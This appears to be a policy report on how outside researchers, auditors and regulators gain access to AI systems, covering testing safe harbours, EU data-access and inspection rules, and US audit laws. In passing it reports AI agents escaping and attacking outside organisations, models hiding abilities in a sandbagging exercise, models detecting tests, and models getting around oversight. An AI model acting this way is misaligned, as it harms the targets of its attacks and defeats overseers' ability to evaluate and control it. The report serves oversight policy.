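In Britain it is a crime to make an indecent image of a child, including an AI-generated one that looks like a photograph. Neither British law nor American federal law has a general exception for testing AI models. The federal law offers a defence to someone who has fewer than three illegal images and promptly destroys or reports them, but this covers possession and would not help a tester who set out to produce them.

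So even a developer has to check its own model indirectly. It can test separately whether the model makes sexual images of adults and ordinary images of children, then infer whether the model could combine the two. But this doesn't show whether a filter would block the combination, which was the most urgent question about Grok.

In November 2025 the British government proposed an amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill that would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations to test whether models can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent. Parliament was still considering the bill when Grok's images spread, so nobody could yet use the provision. If the bill passes, ministers must still set the conditions and authorise particular organisations before any tester is protected.

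There are good reasons to keep the list of authorised testers short. The tests could create new abuse images, and some might show real children whose photographs the model had altered. Testers would need secure storage, rules for destroying the images and support for the people who have to look at them. A small research group might not be able to provide all this.

### Promises not to sue or ban testers

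For most other kinds of testing, a developer could remove much of the risk by promising not to punish the testers. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) proposed two such promises in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses). The developer would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed its rules for reporting problems (a legal safe harbour), and not to close researchers' accounts for that work (a technical safe harbour).

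Account bans are harder to rule out in advance, because the company has to know which accounts belong to researchers. Longpre and colleagues suggested that companies could let independent bodies such as universities choose who gets protected access. At the least, companies could tell researchers why they were banned and let them appeal. Some companies already invited people to test their systems, but they chose the testers themselves and could favour people unlikely to embarrass them.

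*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that people who find a flaw in an AI system file a standard report identifying the system, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it might harm. Developers would run programmes to receive these reports, with legal protection for the people who send them. A central body would pass each report to every developer whose products might be affected, because a prompt that bypasses the safeguards on one company's model often works on others.

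Some companies have adopted parts of the 2024 proposal. OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after seeing an early draft. Anthropic has paid outsiders to look for ways past its classifiers, under programmes that specify what they may attack. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs such programmes for other companies, published a standard safe harbour for good-faith AI research that its customers can adopt.

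All these promises are voluntary. The company decides which products and methods they cover, and can change the terms for future research. The promises also don't bind anyone else, so they would not protect a tester from prosecution over illegal images or from a lawsuit by a person whose photograph the tester altered.

### Whether malicious users could hide behind the promise

The main objection is that anyone caught misusing a model could claim to have been testing it. The user xAI is suing could say he only wanted to see whether Grok's safeguards worked. If companies had to accept such excuses, they would find it harder to stop people from making abusive images or malicious code, and delays in closing accounts could lead to more victims.

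Longpre and colleagues limit the protection to people who follow the rules, so a company can check a user's claim to be a researcher. It can ask whether the user reported the flaw promptly, stopped after gathering enough evidence and kept the output private. Someone who made hundreds of abusive images, shared them and told nobody about the flaw would fail all three tests. The company could also suspend an account while it investigated, as long as it restored the account if the user turned out to be a genuine researcher.

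This answers most of the objection, but some harm happens before anyone can judge good faith. A person planning an attack could obtain dangerous instructions, report the flaw the next day and keep a copy. For the most dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, a company could reasonably require testers to register first and work under supervision. Tests for racial bias or bikini images of consenting adults carry much less risk, so the same conditions would be hard to justify.

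If researchers registered with the developer, it would know which accounts to watch or treat differently. An independent body could keep the register instead, and confirm that an account belonged to a researcher only after the developer had suspended it. The developer would have to trust that body to keep people with bad intentions off the register.

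## Researchers' right to data under the EU Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union law on online services such as social networks, shops and search engines. Article 40 lets researchers obtain internal data from the largest services even if the company objects, and Article 37 requires those services to pay for an independent audit every year. The European Commission enforces both articles, and in August 2026 it extended them to ChatGPT, with effect from January 2027.

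METR's access to Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic agrees to it. A researcher with an approved request under Article 40 would not depend on the company's agreement in this way. But approval is hard to get, and nobody seems to have received it by mid-September 2026, almost a year after applications opened.

### Public data and internal data

Article 40 contains two separate rights, which the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, sets out in its *DSA Article 40 Data Access Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). The regulator handles most requests for internal data because most of the big platforms have their European base in Ireland.

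| | Public data, Article 40(12) | Internal data, Article 40(4) |
|---|---|---|
| In effect since | 2023 | October 2025 |
| Who can apply | Researchers independent of commercial interests, with or without an institution | Researchers at a non-commercial research organisation |
| Who decides | The company | A national regulator |
| Examples | Posts and pictures that any visitor can see | What individual users saw; results of tests on new features |

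The outside counts of Grok's sexualised images used public data. A count of the requests Grok refused would have required internal data.

### How a researcher gets internal data

Each EU country has a regulator called a Digital Services Coordinator. The procedure below combines Article 40 with the detailed rules in *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2050* (2025), known as the delegated act.

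1. The researcher applies through an online portal. The application can go to the coordinator in the researcher's own country, but the coordinator in the country where the platform is based makes the decision.
2. That coordinator checks that the applicant belongs to a research organisation, is independent of commercial interests, has disclosed the project's funding, can keep the data safe and will publish the results free of charge. The data must also be necessary for studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as harm to minors or to elections.
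3. Within 80 working days, the coordinator either sends the company a "reasoned request", with a deadline and conditions, or tells the researcher why it will not. It can take longer if it explains the delay.
4. The company has 15 days to ask for changes. It can argue that it does not have the data, or that access would seriously endanger the security of its service or its confidential information, especially trade secrets. It must also suggest another way to meet the request.
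5. The coordinator has another 15 days to decide, as the text in Hannes Snellman's *Art. 40 DSA* confirms.
6. If the company still disagrees, it can ask for mediation at its own expense. The coordinator does not have to take part, and keeps the final decision. The company can also go to court at any point.

A researcher who passes becomes a "vetted researcher", but only for that project. A request that went through every stage could take about eight months, even without a lawsuit. By then, a chatbot's developer might have replaced the model, though the researcher could still study records of how people had used it.

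Trade secrets get less protection under the Digital Services Act than in OpenAI's agreement with the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. Under the delegated act, commercial considerations can justify changing how a researcher sees the data, but they don't automatically justify refusing access. Coordinators could apply this rule to AI developers without much difficulty, since most of the developers' objections are about how outsiders should get access.

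The delegated act also requires companies to publish catalogues of the data they hold. Researchers can request data that a catalogue leaves out, but they have to guess that it exists and describe it without having seen it. In a September 2026 talk, Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, called the catalogues underdeveloped and highly superficial, according to notes in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026).

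### Conditions on using the data

The coordinator can let the company send researchers a copy of the data, or require a secure environment where they can analyse the data but not take it away. Whoever runs the environment must give each researcher a separate login, keep logs of access and provide enough computing power for the project. The company must supply documents that explain the data and may not restrict which software the researchers use. The law firm Matheson notes that researchers who break the terms can lose access at any time.

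When the data includes personal information, researchers must have a legal basis for using it and must assess the risks to the people concerned. But a reasoned request creates a legal duty to share, so a company cannot refuse simply because privacy law restricts sharing. This could help auditors who need records of how a model is used in practice.

The company also gets no general right to edit the published results. But coordinators can make a non-disclosure agreement a condition of access, so researchers may be unable to publish some of what they see.

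None of these rules ensures that the data is complete. The company extracts it, as OpenAI did for the investigators of the Hugging Face attack. The investigators found gaps in OpenAI's data by comparing it with a second set of records. A vetted researcher would need to request a similar second set from the start and justify it as necessary for the research.

### What has happened to the applications

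Coordinators had received 49 applications by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). Most were for data from social media platforms, and some concerned AI features.

Bruns' notes from 16 September record Weller as saying that coordinators had approved no applications. Twelve days earlier, however, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) wrote in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch was already using vetted access to study Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results. AlgorithmWatch itself, in the week the rules took effect, said only that it had requested data to find out how many people still visited websites after a search and how many just read the summary. Weller's statement is probably right because it is later and covers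 all applications, though it is secondhand.

In the DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026), a research team describes its rejected application for TikTok data. The team applied through the Dutch coordinator on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened. The Irish coordinator rejected the application on 19 February 2026, after about 80 working days, because it failed five of the seven criteria. Two team members had taken part in a pilot where participants discussed the procedure in detail. Researchers without that preparation will probably struggle too.

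Coordinators have some reason to be strict, because a careless researcher could leak the private data of thousands of people, and the first approvals will set a pattern for later ones. But their strictness means that regulators, not companies, have caused the delay so far. If no request has reached a company, nobody has yet tested the most valuable part of the law, the power to overrule a company's objections.

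Once a company based in Ireland receives a request, it also has a duty under Irish law, set out in the Law Reform Commission's *Broadcasting Act 2009* (2009). A company that breaks the DSA can be fined up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

### The fine against X

On 5 December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, of which €40 million was for obstructing researchers' access to public data. The rest concerned X's blue checkmarks and its archive of advertisements. The Commission's reasons became public in January 2026, when a committee of the US House of Representatives released a partly redacted copy of the decision.

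*What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access Under Article 40* (Marsh and Seiling, 2026) summarizes the Commission's findings on X. For the first five months after the duty to provide access took effect, X had no procedure for assessing applications and granted none. In May 2024 it accepted 4.7% of applications. X mentioned only three employees who assessed applications, all part-time. It rejected researchers because they were outside the EU or had no institution, though the law requires neither an EU address nor an institution for access to public data. Marsh and Seiling both work on getting researchers better access, but these details come from the Commission's decision.

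Anyone could buy equivalent access for $5,000 a month, so X could hardly argue that the data was too sensitive to share. The Commission told X to give eligible researchers access free of charge.

The Commission also decided that X could not use its terms of service to stop eligible researchers from scraping public data. X had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate in the United States partly over scraping. In the EU, researchers studying systemic risks now have a much stronger defence against such a claim. X may still block a scraper, but must let the researcher continue if the researcher is eligible. The decision would probably not protect someone who tries to make a chatbot misbehave, because the chatbot's answers are not public until it produces them.

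X had until mid-April 2026 to produce a plan for fixing these problems. It could also ask the EU's General Court to annul the decision. Even without a court case, the Commission imposed the fine more than two years after the duty began, and until then X could turn researchers away without paying anything.

Approval rates still vary greatly between companies. In March 2026, Bruns' blog, Snurblog, reported that X rejected about three quarters of researchers' applications, while TikTok approved about three quarters. The two companies may have received applications of different quality, but a gap that large suggests a company's attitude affects who gets the data.

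### The yearly audits

Under Article 37, a company that runs one of the largest services must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether the service meets its DSA duties. The company chooses and pays the auditor, usually an accounting or consulting firm. The auditor must not have done other work for the company on the matters being audited in the year before the audit, cannot audit the company for more than ten years in a row, and cannot accept a fee that depends on the result.

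Auditors have much stronger access rights than researchers do. The company must give them access to all relevant data and premises and answer their questions, and it must not try to influence their findings. Unlike researchers, auditors do not have to describe each dataset to a regulator and wait 80 working days.

An audit ends in an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the opinion is not fully positive, the auditor recommends changes. The company has a month to report how it will carry them out, or to explain why it won't and what it will do instead. It must publish the audit and its response, but can remove confidential information. The Commission can use a negative opinion in an investigation, but the opinion does not automatically lead to a fine.

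Pornhub's audits show that an auditor under this system can contradict the company that pays it, but also that the company can ignore the auditor for at least a year. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) reports that the site again refused to introduce age verification for all visitors, arguing that this would drive people to less safe sites and put adults' privacy at risk. Its auditor, FTI Consulting, rejected the argument and rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row.

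This is only weak evidence that the audits are thorough. Anyone can visit Pornhub and see whether it checks ages, so FTI did not need its special access to find the problem. It would be stronger evidence if auditors found failures that outsiders can't see. Readers can't easily judge whether they do from the published reports, which Scott and Jahangir describe as long, legalistic and often hard to understand. They add that the reports do not establish whether a service keeps its users safe. The DSA does not create an equivalent of the American board that inspects financial auditors' work, so no specialist body routinely checks whether an auditor tested enough to support its opinion.

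### When the law covers an AI model

Articles 37 and 40 apply to services, so they cover an AI model only when a service that meets their conditions uses it. The service must be a search engine or an online platform, meaning a service that spreads its users' content to the public. It must also have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission must have designated it as "very large".

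ChatGPT met these conditions because it can search the web. The European Commission announced the designation on 31 August 2026 in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* and gave OpenAI four months to comply. According to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*, ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to be designated, and OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users for the search function alone.

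It is unclear how far the law covers the many ChatGPT conversations that involve no search. In a statement quoted in Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*, the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and said it could examine related systems "where applicable". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a related system, whose risks OpenAI would have to assess. But they also note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging. A researcher studying how ChatGPT chooses news sources therefore has a stronger claim to data than one studying how it answers suicidal teenagers without searching the web.

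An AI feature can also be covered as part of another very large service. AI Overviews, for example, are part of Google's search engine, and the Commission's investigation of Grok concerns its use on X. Claude had not been designated when the Commission announced its decision on ChatGPT. A model that a developer uses only for its own research has no public users, so Article 40 would almost certainly not have given outsiders access to the OpenAI model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack.

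The type of risk also limits what researchers can request. The DSA lists risks involving illegal content, fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health and users' well-being, among others. A researcher might argue that a chatbot's help with cyberattacks threatens public security, but the delegated act's examples of data mostly concern users, recommendations, advertising and moderation. The delegated act does not mention model weights, and no decision has settled whether a researcher could demand access to them.

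The right to public data is also less useful for ChatGPT than for X, because most ChatGPT conversations are private. Internal data could be much more useful. From January 2027, a university team could request records of conversations that involved a search and OpenAI's pre-release tests of the search function, then compare them. The team would need the Irish coordinator's approval, but not OpenAI's. The Commission can go further than researchers because, under the DSA, it can order a designated service to provide access to its databases and algorithms and explain them. It has separate powers over AI models under the EU's AI Act.

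## The European Commission's power to inspect general-purpose AI models

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, lets the European Commission inspect general-purpose AI models even if the developer objects. These models can do many different tasks and include those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test a model or appoint outside experts to test it, and fine a company that refuses, but by early December it had only asked questions. The experts would have a right of access under public law, whereas METR can work inside Anthropic only because Anthropic agreed.

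### From a request for information to a fine

The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises these models. The strictest duties apply to models with systemic risk, which are advanced enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from cyberattacks.

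Article 91, Article 90, Article 92, Article 93 and Article 101 of the Act set out the steps below.

| Step | When the Commission can take it | What the company risks |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | It needs the information to check compliance, or the scientific panel needs it for its own work | A fine for not answering, or for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer |
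| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel suspects a concrete risk at EU level, or thinks a model meets the conditions for systemic risk | Further investigation, but no fine for the alert itself |
| Evaluation of the model (Article 92) | The company's information is not enough to check compliance, or the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks | A fine for not giving access |
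| Corrective measures (Article 93) | They are "necessary and appropriate"; to demand that a company reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised serious concern | A fine for not complying; possible withdrawal of the model |
| Fine (Article 101) | The company broke the rules or refused a demand, intentionally or through negligence | Up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

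Under Article 92, an alert from the scientific panel is one reason to investigate systemic risks, but the AI Office can also start an investigation without one after consulting the AI Board, where the member states are represented. Article 18 of the panel's rules (2025) requires a simple majority to issue an alert, so at least 31 of the panel's 60 independent experts must agree. The Commission can still decide not to act on an alert.

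For any company with an annual turnover above €500 million, the 3% limit is higher than €15 million. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The maximum is the same for refusing an evaluation as for breaking the safety rules, so a company with a serious fault to hide might be tempted to refuse and pay. The Commission could still ask it to withdraw the model.

In an urgent case, the Commission can temporarily bar a model from the EU market before it opens formal proceedings, if the evidence suggests at first sight that the company has broken the law and there is a risk of serious damage. A temporary ban would take effect much faster than a fine, and it is closer to the American threat against Chinese companies' shares.

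Before imposing a fine, the Commission has to send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply of up to 50 pages. The company can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### What inspectors can demand to see

Article 92 mentions access through APIs and to source code. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since 10 August, gives a much longer list. The Commission can ask for a model's weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using the model. It can also ask for every level of access the company's employees have. The company must not impose technical limits that would seriously hinder the evaluation.

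With the weights, inspectors could probably train a copy of the model to find out whether it was hiding an ability. This kind of training helped the blue team in the sandbagging game. With access to the hosting infrastructure, inspectors could also hash the weights on the servers, without relying on the company's staff, to check that customers are getting the model the inspectors tested.

The Commission can also require the company to switch off any logging of the inspectors' activity. This is a considerable advantage over testing through an ordinary account, though it would not stop the model from detecting a test.

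Inspectors have much weaker rights to question people. Article 92 and the implementing regulation cover access to the model but give inspectors no right to interview employees or search offices. The AI Office can hold a "structured dialogue" with the company about its internal tests and safeguards, and it can send written questions under Article 91, but the company would choose who answers. An engineer who knew that a team had ignored a warning might never speak to an inspector. The Commission's whistleblower tool could help, but only if the engineer came forward.

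### Experts who work for the Commission

The Commission can appoint a member of the scientific panel directly, choose someone from a standing list of experts, or hire an evaluator through a public tender. The developer has no say in the choice, though it can object that an expert is unqualified or not independent. The Commission can dismiss the expert on that ground only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves the claim.

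When judging whether an expert is independent, the Commission must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with an AI company. It must also consider the expert's contracts with any such company over at least the previous 12 months, and the expert's earlier work for the Commission. Experts must declare their interests and remain independent throughout their appointment.

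The rule on contracts could affect many of the most experienced evaluators. METR has agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, while Apollo Research and Transluce have worked with OpenAI. The regulation requires the Commission to consider such contracts but does not exclude everyone who has one. If the Commission read the rule strictly, it would be left with people who had rarely examined a leading model from the inside. A lenient reading would let it appoint evaluators who hoped for more work from the company they were inspecting. The Commission could reduce this conflict by assigning METR, for example, to a developer with which it had no agreement.

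Experts must also protect whatever they learn. The Commission checks their security arrangements before appointing them, and they must maintain these arrangements throughout the appointment. This addresses developers' main worry, theft, without letting developers choose the inspector.

The experts' right of access comes with less freedom to publish. They evaluate the model on the Commission's behalf, must keep business secrets confidential, and have no right under the regulation to publish their own report. An expert who found something alarming would have to rely on the Commission to tell the public, whereas METR can publish its findings about Anthropic without approval.

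### External evaluation under the Code of Practice

The Act requires developers to test models with systemic risk but allows them to do the testing themselves. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025, goes further than the Act on testing. Companies can use its voluntary commitments to show that they comply with the Act. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

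The Code requires signatories to run their own tests and also to have "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models (quoted in AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*). According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, the access these evaluators should get can include activations, gradients, word probabilities, the model's written reasoning, and the versions with the fewest safeguards. A signatory that followed this fully would give its evaluators much more than black-box access.

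A signatory can go without an external evaluator in two cases, one of which is that it could not find a qualified evaluator after reasonable efforts. The think tank interface had proposed making this the only exception and requiring a four-week search first. It also wanted the AI Office to accredit evaluators, so that companies would feel safer sharing secrets with them.

The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe" to one already shown to comply with the Code. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the comparison relies partly on benchmark results. The exception saves a company from repeating an expensive evaluation after a trivial update, but two versions with similar scores can still behave differently. For example, Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 reacted very differently when peralice told them that a task was part of a benchmark. Comparing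 benchmark scores could easily miss a change like that.

A developer can also avoid the commitment by not signing the Code and showing compliance in some other way. While the Code was a draft, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register argued that external assessment should be voluntary because the Act accepts either internal or external testing. That reading of the Act is reasonable, so the requirement for external assessment depends heavily on companies choosing to sign. The Commission has some influence over that choice because it considers commitments under the Code when it sets a fine.

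The Code's evaluators are separate from the Commission's experts. Developers that sign the Code arrange for their own evaluators, so the evaluators' access still depends on an agreement with the developer. The Commission has invited specialists to a workshop on what qualifications these evaluators should have.

### The requests sent since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of getting its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, since 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler's firm represents AI developers before the regulator.

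According to Mondaq, one set of requests covered safety, security, independent external evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The other set, about how companies complied with copyright law, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data. Mätzler reports that developers of models with systemic risk also got questions about their additional duties.

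For general-purpose models, Article 91 requires the company to supply the requested information, and Article 101 allows a fine if it does not. The requests' title, "Simple request for information", may have confused some recipients because, according to Mondaq, a company does not have to answer a "simple" request about certain AI products.

In October the Commission confirmed that it had also questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about their models' attacks on outside organisations. The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that both companies had told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office sent formal requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient.

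Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission asked further questions in November about how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January, citing people familiar with the matter (*Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*). A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests and was assessing the replies. So more than four months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still relying on OpenAI's written answers. The METR and Redwood researchers had far weaker rights than the Commission, but they were inside OpenAI's offices eight days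 after the company admitted responsibility.

The delay has several possible explanations. The AI Office got its enforcement powers only after the attack. If it wants to evaluate a model because the information it has is insufficient, it must first have requested information, though this does not apply when it is investigating a systemic risk. Bloomberg notes that the investigations could worsen relations with the United States, whose president accuses the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

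### Whether the Commission has enough people

In July 2025 the independent experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter warned that the AI Office had excellent staff but not many of them. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200, according to their statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would develop models with systemic risk. A safety unit of 100 would have about 7 to 20 people per company, compared with the six METR has at Anthropic. But some of the unit would have other work, and the drafters expected hundreds of models to pass the training threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed that threshold.

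They also thought the Commission recruited too slowly and paid too little. They recommended the approach of the UK AI Security Institute, which seeks out specialists, pays technical staff unusually well for a government body and has hired from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The institute has no law to enforce, so it can test only what developers let it see. The AI Office has stronger powers but may find it harder to hire people who can use them.

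Outside experts could fill part of the gap. The panel's 60 members include people who could evaluate a model, and the Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, according to Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. But the panel is an advisory body rather than an inspection team, and its members would need time and computing power to evaluate models.

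Inspectors would also need a secure place to examine the models. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the technology site Heise, reported in September that the Commission was building its own secure test environments and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about them. Inspectors could start earlier on a developer's premises, but the Commission would then depend on the developer's equipment.

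Based on estimates by Brundage and colleagues, auditing 5 to 15 companies once a year at AAL-2 would cost a rough minimum of $5 million to $15 million, and audits at AAL-3 would cost more.

Some campaigners think the Commission still relies too heavily on companies' own statements. In a November open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell asked for the Commission to have the capacity to verify the computing power and test results that developers report. They also wanted it to be ready to follow its requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

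### Models that the Act may not cover

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, quoted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. The Commission could therefore be unable to inspect the OpenAI research model behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which powered the rest, would be much easier to inspect because it is now publicly available.

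Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Code gives this argument some support, because signatories promise a safety framework that takes account of the models they are developing or using, as well as those they sell. OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code.

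The Commission could therefore have good grounds to ask whether OpenAI followed its framework during the test. It would have more trouble demanding the research model's weights, because Article 92 gives access to general-purpose models and the definition of that term appears to exclude this one. If the courts accept that reading, a developer could use a dangerous model internally for months without the Commission being able to test it.

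A developer can also keep a finished model off the EU market. Europeans would lose access to it, but someone elsewhere could still use it in a cyberattack against them. The rules cover models that were on sale before August 2025, though their developers have extra time to comply.

A company with no office in Europe is not exempt if it sells there. It may have to appoint a representative in the EU, to whom the Commission can send its demands. Arab48 reports that Chinese companies were among those that received the August requests. Inspectors could test a foreign company's model remotely, but collecting a fine would be difficult if the company had no assets in the EU. The Commission could then restrict sales of the model, but if the company had published the weights, anyone who had downloaded them would still have a copy.

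### Who can start an evaluation and read the result

A private auditor that suspects a fault has no right to start an evaluation. It can use the AI Office's complaint tool or try to persuade the scientific panel to issue an alert, but the Commission decides what to do next. Companies that build products on someone else's model have a slightly stronger position, because if their complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission must let them give their views before closing the case.

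Neither Article 92 nor the implementing regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, signatories to the Code are expected to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports only when this is needed to reduce risks, and a model that counts as similarly safe can be exempt.

In proceedings that may lead to a fine, the Commission can require a company to justify each claim of confidentiality in documents that the Commission may disclose, and to describe what it has removed. The Commission can overrule the company if the information is not really secret or if there is an overriding interest in disclosing it. This gives the developer less control than OpenAI had over the METR and Redwood report.

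The Commission has reasons to say little, including its duty to protect business secrets and the risk of a lawsuit. It has not published a list of the companies it questioned in August, so the public cannot tell which ones had to explain their external evaluations or what they answered.

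## Audit laws in the United States, from New York City to Illinois and California

The European Commission can send its own experts to examine a model, while American laws mostly rely on private auditors, usually hired by the company they audit. New York City has required audits of hiring software since 2023, and Illinois will require the largest AI developers to be audited from 2028. California will regulate AI auditors but does not require anyone to hire one.

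### New York City's law on hiring tools

Local Law 144 covers employers that use software to score or rank people for jobs and promotions in New York City. An employer must have an independent auditor check the tool for bias within the year before using it. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates at least ten business days' notice. The auditor must not have helped build or use the tool, and must not have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's maker.

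The audit required by Local Law 144 is mostly arithmetic. For each sex and each racial or ethnic group, the auditor divides the share of candidates the tool selects by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If a tool selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 0.75. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the law sets no pass mark, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool, though it risks a lawsuit under other laws.

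The law applies only if the tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does so if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it override other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is exempt. Each employer decides for itself whether it is exempt, and nobody outside the company can see how much weight a recruiter gives to a score.

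For *Null Compliance*, a 2024 study by Lucas Wright and colleagues, 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates, so fewer than 5% of the employers had published an audit. The researchers could not conclude that the rest were breaking the law, because some may have had no such tool and others may have decided that theirs was exempt. Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. The tools may have been fair, but employers with bad results could also have decided that the law did not apply and published nothing.

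The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, with fines of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's enforcement. The department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. It had also checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The staff also made test calls to the city's helpline, which failed to direct 75% of the calls to the department.

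Waiting for complaints was never likely to work, since a rejected candidate rarely knows that software was involved.

### What Illinois will audit

Illinois drew the scope of its law more tightly, using numerical thresholds that are harder to dispute than "substantially assists". Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines a frontier model as one whose training took more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The audit requirement applies to developers of these models whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A new company with little revenue could therefore use investors' money to train a very capable model without having to undergo the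 audit.

From 1 January 2028, each large developer must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Every year the developer must hire an independent auditor to report whether it has substantially complied, describe any significant departures and assess its internal controls.

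The developer writes the framework, so the auditor mainly checks whether the developer kept its own promises. An auditor could report that the developer skipped a test it had promised to run, but would have little basis for objecting that the test was too easy.

The part of the Act that the auditor checks also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer claimed that its model could not help with a cyberattack on a power grid, the auditor could ask the developer for its evidence. The developer would have a defence if the claim was made in good faith and was reasonable at the time.

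The Act also covers models that are not for sale, because a developer's framework must address risks from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. An Illinois auditor could therefore examine how a company managed a research model like the one behind most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack. The European Commission may have no power to inspect such a model.

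### What the auditor can see

The developer must give the auditor "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the Act. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises, forbid copying and restrict note-taking. Most of these restrictions reduce the risk of theft without hiding anything from the auditor. But an auditor without notes would struggle to show how it reached a conclusion, and nobody else could check its work.

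The Act does not mention access to the models or staff. A developer could argue that "materials" means only documents. If the framework promised a filter against hacking requests, the auditor might have to persuade the company that testing the filter was reasonably necessary. The Act provides no quick way to settle such a dispute.

Employees also have little protection if they talk to the auditor. The Act protects staff who work on the most serious incidents when they report a danger or a violation to state or federal authorities or to certain people inside the company, but not when they report it to the auditor. An engineer who told the auditor that a team had switched off a monitoring tool could have less protection than one who told the Attorney General, unless another law applied. Employees may well notice this difference after OpenAI's dismissals in October.

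### Who reads the report, and what a violation costs

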